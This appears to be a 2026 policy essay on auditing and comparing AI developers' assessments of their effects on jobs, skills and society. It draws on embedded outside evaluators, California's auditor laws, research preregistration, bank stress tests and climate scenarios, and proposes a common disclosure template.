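The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for developers near the frontier and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced. In January, it described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible. Fennimore's assessment would need at least level 2, because an auditor at level 1 takes the company's statements largely on trust and couldn't detect cherry-picking. At $1 million, a level 2 audit would cost a fifth as much as a year of testing the trainees.

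But the proposal wouldn't cover most of the assessment. It concentrates on harms that can be linked directly to what a company does or fails to do. One of its four categories, "emergent social phenomena", includes addiction to AI and emotional dependence on it, so an auditor could ask what Fennimore knows about people like the widower. The proposal leaves out economic transformation and the gradual loss of skills. Brundage and colleagues don't oppose audits of these subjects and think that requiring companies to disclose more about them could be useful. They exclude them essentially because of the attribution problem, which is a weaker reason for excluding them from an assessment than from a safety audit, because an auditor can check whether Fennimore estimated its share of the lost trainee posts honestly without knowing the true share.

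#### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators began working inside AI companies in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

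OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's first results from Anthropic are a good test of these publication rights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether they mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see how much of the argument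 is missing, but can't check the argument.

This access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a substantial speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

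The public wording wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the omission is the kind that matters most in an assessment, because a reader would assume something comfortably below the threshold. Only someone with both versions could have noticed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

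METR's earlier reviews contain other practices worth copying. In May, when Anthropic was due to revise a risk report that METR had already reviewed, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. Readers needed the original to see what Anthropic changed after the outside review. For that review, METR received five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

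Hardly any of this work concerns effects on society. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the consultancy's tasks as attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. OpenAI lists autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks among the subjects of its outside tests of GPT-5, and neither company's list includes jobs, friendship or skills.

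METR's estimate of the research speed-up helps indirectly, because how fast AI will improve is one of the main assumptions in any long-term forecast. The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward within days of METR's publication. An evaluator with the same access as METR could check how many customers have replaced staff, or which user studies the company has shelved. The agreed scope would first have to include those questions, and the team would need labour economists and psychologists. EconoTimes reports a similar view from Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, who said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

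Züger and colleagues designed an interview method that covers social and economic effects. They intend it for researchers, charities and public bodies, and it deliberately offers no certificate or legal check. An auditor could use it to find out what Fennimore's staff and customers have noticed, but not to test a forecast of the national job market.

#### Laws on who may audit

California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the laws cover. OpenAI supported both bills, although Lehane would prefer federal requirements (2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The Business Software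 Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. California doesn't require developers to assess their effects on jobs or skills, so nobody has to audit such an assessment. If the state ever did require one, it would already have a list of auditors. Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly independent audits of major developers, but under a safety law.

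The standards for those audits could still turn out broader. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a version of the bill in which the commission writing the standards would include someone who represents workers' legal and economic interests. For its more demanding "advanced" standards, the commission would have to consider whether a system's risk was appropriate given the populations it affects. That version still focused on safety, reliability and security.

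The committee also quotes Anthropic's proposal for what an evaluator should publish about a catastrophic-risk report. The evaluator would judge whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous its analysis is and whether the company's redactions were appropriate, and would state any disagreement with the report's main claims. The same criteria would work just as well for an assessment of effects on jobs. The check on redactions is the most useful, because without it a company could publish a favorable review of a report that nobody else can read.

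### Who pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on a company's money or goodwill have a reason to judge it leniently. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations, and that Accenture is already the largest business user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic says the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither kind of funding exists yet.

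Fennimore would face the same problem acutely, because the obvious firms to audit it, the large accountancy firms, are also its best customers. A partner who has just replaced 200 trainees with Fennimore's model would have a conflict of interest in judging how the model affects trainees.

METR avoids part of the problem. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it free access to their models. METR still needs the companies' permission to do the work, so a company that disliked a review could refuse to cooperate next time. Only a legal right of access like the one in Europe would remove that threat.

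California's rules on auditor independence became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join Fennimore the week after signing the report. The law also bans any interest that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

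### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

The best-known allegation that an AI developer held back unwelcome findings came in December 2025, when *Wired* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team faced a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

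OpenAI rejected that account. A spokesman said the team's work was rigorous and helped the public understand where AI brings benefits and where it may cause disruption. He also said the company had expanded the team's scope. In an internal message, strategy chief Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects but also build solutions to them, because it was releasing the technology and not just studying it.

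Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because it is about papers they haven't seen. OpenAI has since published its estimate that 18% of US jobs are at high risk of automation. That is an unwelcome finding for an AI company, so publishing it is some evidence against a general ban on bad news, but a company can publish one such study and still shelve another. Kwon's argument is a reasonable description of a company's role but a poor rule for deciding what to publish, because people outside OpenAI may have better solutions and can't work on a problem they haven't heard about.

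An auditor could have made progress with a simple list showing each study the team had begun, what happened to it, and who made that decision. If half the favourable drafts but only a tenth of the unfavourable ones had been published, OpenAI would have needed a strong justification for the difference.

### Paying outsiders to do the research

Developers also fund research by outsiders. Anthropic's Economic Futures Program, which began in June 2025, offered grants of up to $50,000 for studies of AI's economic effects. Later that year, OpenAI announced up to $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health. Such grants can pay for a useful analysis of existing data, but $50,000 is 1% of what Fennimore would need to test its trainees for one year.

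Research funded by a developer can still be useful. Anthropic supported the experiment in which programmers learned less with an AI assistant, and the researchers published that finding. A more serious problem than the source of funding is that the developer usually decides which questions get funded and controls the data needed to answer them.

Facebook's owner, Meta, took unusual care to protect the independence of outside academics when it worked with them on research into the 2020 US election. Meta didn't pay the academics, and they had the final say over the content of the main papers. The teams registered their plans before analysing the results. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, judged the research rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission". Meta's staff knew what data existed, but the academics could request only the data they knew about.

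Registering a study doesn't prevent a company from changing its product while the study runs. One registered experiment compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed posts in chronological order. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the usual feed probably contained less misinformation than it normally did. Fennimore could create the same problem by making its model stricter with trainees in the year of a study. An auditor should therefore ask for a log of product changes as well as the research plan.

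### Registering studies before the results are known

Medicine has the most experience with registration, in which researchers publicly record what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they see any results. Anyone can then look for registered studies that were never published.

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues used the US drug regulator's records to trace 74 trials of antidepressants. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Doctors who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the regulator considered only 51% positive.

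The same arithmetic applies to AI. If Fennimore runs 20 separate studies of a model that has no effect on learning, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will find a statistically significant benefit by luck. If Fennimore publishes only that study, an auditor who checks its data and reruns its code will find nothing wrong. With a register of all 20 studies, the auditor would recognize the benefit as a chance result.

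Registration works only if someone compares the plans with the papers. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as planned. The others left out planned measurements or added new ones without telling readers. Fennimore's auditor could make the same comparison every year with a list of studies and a few days' work.

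Usage data are harder to deal with because the developer's analysts see them every day and could write a plan after noticing which result looks good. To prevent this, Fennimore could deposit its analysis code with the auditor before the next quarter begins and run it only on that quarter's data. The assessment could still include exploratory findings if Fennimore labelled them as such.

Fennimore could also commit to publishing each registered study within a year of its planned end, whatever the result, and let the auditor announce any that are overdue. The company might then register only studies it expects to produce favorable results. To limit this, the auditor or the people Fennimore consults could choose some of the questions, starting with whether third-year trainees can still find the errors in a set of accounts.

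## How assessments from different developers could be compared

An auditor could approve assessments from two rival developers, Fennimore and Tarrant, and readers still might not be able to tell which company expects its model to eliminate more jobs. The table shows how two assessments written in good faith could differ.

| | Fennimore | Tarrant |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A world in which customers use rivals' models | A world without general-purpose AI |
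| Horizon | 2031 | 2041 |
| Definition of AGI | AI that could do most office work | AI to which employers have handed over most office work |
| Population | Accountants in the United States | Accountants and bookkeepers worldwide |
| Unit | Jobs | Hours of paid work |
| Headline result | 1% fewer jobs | 30% fewer hours |

The two companies could hold identical beliefs about the future even though Tarrant's model looks thirty times as harmful. Tarrant looks ten years further ahead and includes bookkeepers, whose work is easier to automate. Hours can also fall without anyone losing a job, if people work shorter weeks. If both companies give a forecast for "five years after AGI", Fennimore's five years could start a decade before Tarrant's. Anthropic's and OpenAI's exposure figures already cause this kind of confusion, because the same percentage means different things in each.

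Developers could remove most of these differences by agreeing to use the same dates, units and occupations. Agreeing on a baseline is harder, because different baselines suit different questions.

### The baseline problem in numbers

Suppose Fennimore and Tarrant are the only developers selling accounting models, they have equally large customers, and both now count American accounting and bookkeeping jobs in 2031. Each company's customers employ 500,000 fewer people than they would without AI, so the total loss is a million jobs. If Fennimore withdrew its model, its customers would switch to Tarrant's, which is nearly as good, and 480,000 of the 500,000 jobs would be lost anyway. Compared with that scenario, Fennimore's model eliminates only 20,000 jobs, and Tarrant can make the same calculation for its own model.

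| Baseline | Fennimore reports | Tarrant reports | Sum | Share of the actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world without AI, counting only the developer's own customers | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| A world in which the rival serves those customers | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 4% |

If both companies use the second baseline, 960,000 lost jobs appear in neither report. The figure of 20,000 is the right one for deciding whether Fennimore alone should withdraw its model, but a government needs the figure of one million to decide how much retraining to pay for, or whether all developers should slow down together.

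The second figure also depends heavily on timing. If Tarrant needed a year to take over Fennimore's customers, all 500,000 people would have kept their jobs for that year. Over five years, Fennimore's model would then eliminate 580,000 job-years (a job-year is one job for one year). That is 23%, instead of 4%, of the 2.5 million job-years lost when the comparison is a world without AI.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies already measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend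 on what competitors do. Each company can reasonably argue that pausing alone would achieve little, but if they all act on that argument, none of them will pause.

### Keeping the total in view

The easiest remedy is for every developer to report both figures. However, the 20,000 figure depends on Fennimore's guess about its rivals, and Fennimore looks better if it guesses that they are strong. An auditor could compare that guess with Fennimore's sales plan, which may well describe its model as far ahead of theirs.

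Developers could instead each report a share of an estimated total for the whole field. The shares would add up to the total by design, but someone has to choose a rule for dividing it. The simplest rule uses each developer's share of AI use. A more principled one, which economists call the Shapley value, averages the difference a developer makes over every order in which the developers could have arrived. If Fennimore had arrived first, it would have served everyone and eliminated 980,000 jobs. If it arrives after Tarrant, it adds 20,000 to the losses, so its share is the average of the two figures, 500,000.

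When the rivals are equal, the two rules give the same result. If Tarrant's model were weaker and would have eliminated only 700,000 jobs on its own, Fennimore's share under the second rule would rise to 640,000 and Tarrant's would fall to 360,000, even if they had equally many customers. This seems fair, because Fennimore is harder to replace. But with ten developers, someone would have to estimate the job losses for 1,023 different combinations of companies, and nobody could do that credibly. Shares of use are more practical, although they would differ depending on whether use was measured in tasks, hours or revenue.

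A third option is for a public body to assess the whole field using data from developers. Public bodies already do some of this work. *AI and the US labour market* (Pommer, 2026), for example, examined AI's effects on US employment growth for the European Central Bank. A statistics office could also collect confidential figures from every developer, whereas rivals that exchanged sales forecasts directly might break competition law. But Fennimore couldn't tell from a national total what to change about its own model, and a developer that only hands over data has less reason to think about the consequences.

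The first and third options work best together. A public body would publish the total, and each developer would report both of its own figures and explain how they relate to that total. Dividing the total exactly among developers matters only if money depends on the division, for example if a government charged developers for retraining workers.

### When companies choose their own form

Without common rules, companies mostly write statements that nobody can compare. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used an AI model to classify what 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies said about AI. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports discussed the risk with any substance.

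| Rating | Meaning | Example | Share of the 2025 reports that mentioned AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Could appear unchanged in any company's report | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" | About 11% |
| Moderate | Names an area of risk, but not how the harm would happen or what the company is doing about it | New AI rules may affect the company's legal obligations | 78.5% |
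| Substantive | Describes how the harm would happen, with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets | The company has set aside £5 million to bring three systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated date | 10.4% |

British law requires these companies to describe their main risks, and non-binding official guidance says the descriptions should be specific to the company. Jaworski and Sutton suggest several reasons for the vagueness, including fear of liability, a wish to show regulators that the company is aware of the subject, and boards that don't yet have anything specific to report. They can't tell from the text which is right. The line between "moderate" and "substantive" also depends on judgement, and they checked their method only on reports from large companies. Still, the gap between 41% and 4% is too large for borderline cases to explain easily.

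After checking by hand, Jaworski and Sutton found only four annual reports in the whole collection that described an actual incident caused by AI. Companies write these reports for investors, so the count is weak evidence of how many incidents there were.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of US companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though often in generic terms. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) found that companies cover many of the same topics, such as bias and privacy, but that the substance of their disclosures varies greatly. AI developers also report their environmental impacts in different ways, which Partnership on AI considers a strong reason to set standards.

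Outsiders can sometimes apply common criteria to developers' documents after they are written. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Because the criteria were the same for everyone, the researchers could also calculate that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54% (the paper's results section gives 51%). A developer can therefore see which improvements its rivals have already found feasible.

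These scores cover only what companies have written, so a developer that promises a lot and does little can score well. Rankings also depend on which evidence the scorers count. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, whereas another project that looked beyond the frameworks gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. (SaferAI, the group that did the scoring, had also helped G42 write the framework that came third.)

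Scoring assessments can't supply content that they leave out. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes, in an update on developers' frameworks, that developers often don't explicitly connect a model's capabilities with its possible real-world effects. Outsiders can compare forecasts of lost jobs only if developers answer the same question.

### Bank stress tests

Central banks get comparable answers by choosing the scenario themselves. In a stress test, a supervisor describes an imaginary crisis and each bank estimates its losses. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes a test of seven banking groups that provide 75% of bank lending to the British economy. In the scenario, the economy shrinks by 5%, house prices fall by 28% and unemployment peaks at 8.5%. The Bank says the scenario isn't a forecast, so the banks don't need to agree on how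 likely it is.

The test has five main steps:

1. The Bank publishes the path of each economic variable over five years.
2. Each bank starts from its accounts on the same date, December 31, 2024, and uses its own models to turn the scenario into losses.
3. It enters the results in standard templates with standard definitions, and explains where it relied on judgement.
4. The Bank's staff make their own estimates, which helps them to spot banks that have been too optimistic.
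5. The Bank publishes results for each bank and for the whole system, and uses them to help decide how much capital banks should hold.

In the 2025 test, the banks' combined capital fell from 14.5% of their risk-weighted assets to 11%, and none needed to raise more capital, according to Mortgage Solutions (2025).

The Bank of England's guidance also includes a rule for the baseline problem. In a crisis, each bank could protect itself by lending less and assuming that others would serve its customers. If they all did so, every bank's plan would look safe while businesses ran out of credit. The Bank therefore publishes paths for the main kinds of lending in Britain, and each bank must assume it keeps at least its existing share.

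The same rule would work for AI. A public body could write a scenario in which AI does 40% of American accounting work by 2031. A developer with 30% of today's AI use in accounting would have to assess the effects of at least 12 of those 40 percentage points, rather than attributing them to its rivals. Market shares in AI change quickly, so the assumed share would often be wrong for a particular company, but the developers' assessments would together cover all 40 points.

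Other parts of the method would be harder to copy. The Bank sets a scenario's severity by starting from the worst 1% of past economic changes in rich countries, but AGI has no such history. A bank also estimates losses on its own loans, while Fennimore would have to estimate effects on people it has no records about. A bank's supervisor can make it hold more capital, but no regulator has similar power over a developer's effects on jobs or skills.

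The Bank of England's exploratory tests, which it uses for new or structural risks, as it did for climate change in 2021, are a closer match. However, the Bank usually publishes only combined results. Combined results for AGI developers would help a government to plan but wouldn't let readers compare the developers.

After a parliamentary committee called for AI-specific stress tests, Breeden (2026) wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank of England was analysing a range of plausible economic outcomes from AI. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering turmoil caused by AI for its next exploratory test of the whole financial system, but hasn't decided. The test would examine financial firms, not AI developers, but the Bank would have to write a detailed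 AI scenario, which developers could reuse if the Bank published it.

Small developers wouldn't need to take part in a full exercise. According to the Bank of England's *Stress testing non-systemic banks and building societies*, smaller banks run their own tests, using published scenarios as a template and a guide to how severe their tests should be.

### Shared climate scenarios

Climate researchers have agreed on common scenarios without a supervisor to impose them. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five accounts of how the world could develop this century, ranging from sustainable growth to rivalry between regions. Brian O'Neill and colleagues described them in *The roads ahead* (2017), and other researchers produced matching figures for population, education and economic growth. Teams with different models of energy and land use calculate emissions from the same figures, and climate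 modellers calculate the warming from those emissions.

When two climate modelling teams start from the same pathway and get different emissions, the difference must come from their models. AI developers could make the same kind of comparison by using the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress that Karger and colleagues gave to economists. If Fennimore forecast a 5% loss of accounting jobs in the moderate scenario and Tarrant forecast 25%, readers would know that the companies disagreed mainly about how employers and customers would respond, rather than about how fast AI will improve.

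The basic pathways also leave out new climate policies, so that researchers can add one and measure the difference it makes. Fennimore could similarly report each scenario with and without its own mitigation measures. Readers would then see how many jobs Fennimore expected its paid trainee posts to save.

Shared scenarios can mislead people who forget that they have no probabilities attached. For years, many climate studies presented a scenario with very high emissions as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that this was misleading, because such high emissions had become increasingly unlikely. An AI developer could make the opposite mistake and present the slow scenario as normal, so every developer should have to report results for all the scenarios. AI scenarios would also go out of date much faster than climate scenarios, so they could be updated yearly.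 Each update could keep one old scenario so that readers can tell whether a forecast changed because the scenarios changed or because the developer revised its views.

The climate approach is easier to start because a few developers could adopt common scenarios without waiting for a law, but the banking approach is better at stopping companies from leaving things out of their assessments.

### A minimum common template

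A template should fix the questions and let developers choose their methods, as the Bank of England does. If every developer had to use the same economic model, their answers would be easy to compare but would all share its errors. The table shows a possible minimum template, with invented entries for Fennimore.

| Field | What every developer would enter | Fennimore's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Results for each shared scenario, then for the one the developer uses in its own planning | Slow, moderate and rapid progress, plus its sales plan |
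| Definition of AGI | Which tasks, how well, and whether AI could do them or employers have handed them over | AI that could do 90% of office tasks as well as an expert |
| Dates | The same years for everyone | 2028, 2031 and 2041 |
| Population | Countries, official occupation codes and age groups, including people who don't use AI | American accountants and bookkeepers, with those under 26 shown separately |
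| Baselines | One figure against a world without general-purpose AI, and one against a world in which rivals serve the same customers | 500,000 and 20,000 jobs lost by 2031 |
| Share of use | The developer's share of AI use in the field, on an agreed measure | 50% of accounting tasks done with AI |
| Work and pay | Full-time jobs, hours and typical pay, each with a range that has an 80% chance of containing the result | 350,000 to 700,000 jobs lost against a world without AI |
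| Skills and judgement | Results of tests that people take without AI, compared with results from before the release | Third-year trainees find 15% fewer planted errors |
| Social effects and institutions | At least one measure of each, or a reason for expecting little effect | Little effect expected on friendship; 92% of test appeals against wrong tax bills succeed within 90 days |
| Unlisted effects | Anything important that the other fields miss, and how the developer looked for it | Town councils can't find volunteers who are able to check their accounts |
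| Record | Changes since the last edition, earlier forecasts beside the results, and decisions that the assessment altered | It forecast that 10% of firms would let the model work unsupervised, and 14% did; it delayed a feature that files accounts automatically |

The last field is included partly because Stelling and colleagues noticed that some developers had weakened their safety commitments between versions without a clear explanation. Readers would have found this hard to spot without a list of changes. A template would also give auditors the criteria they lack.

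The entry for unlisted effects can't be compared between developers in the way the others can. It is included because the most serious objection to templates is that they draw attention away from effects nobody thought to list. A template for social networks written in 2010 would probably have had a field for privacy but none for ethnic violence. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) acknowledges that its own criteria for judging developers' policies are also unlikely to be exhaustive.

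Leaving developers free to choose their subjects hasn't produced much variety. Nine of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues scored monitor only two to four kinds of risk, mostly the same ones, and none scored above 10% for having a way to find new kinds. A required field where developers describe how they searched for new kinds of risk would improve on that.

The other danger is box-ticking. In the British study, 64.5% of the 2025 reports that named an AI supplier counted as substantive on that subject, partly because naming a supplier was enough to meet one of the criteria. Fennimore could likewise fill every row of the template with precise figures from a carelessly built model. Auditors could catch some of this, and checking earlier forecasts against outcomes would expose more after a few years. Empty or careless entries are also easier to notice when a rival has filled in the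 same field properly.

The list of fields can change over time. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition of its index and added two, so the index covers new concerns and readers can still compare most of the grades across editions. Developers could do the same with the template. Each year, bookkeepers, teachers and other people outside the industry could choose one new effect for every developer to investigate. An effect that several developers had independently reported as missing from the template could also get its own field.
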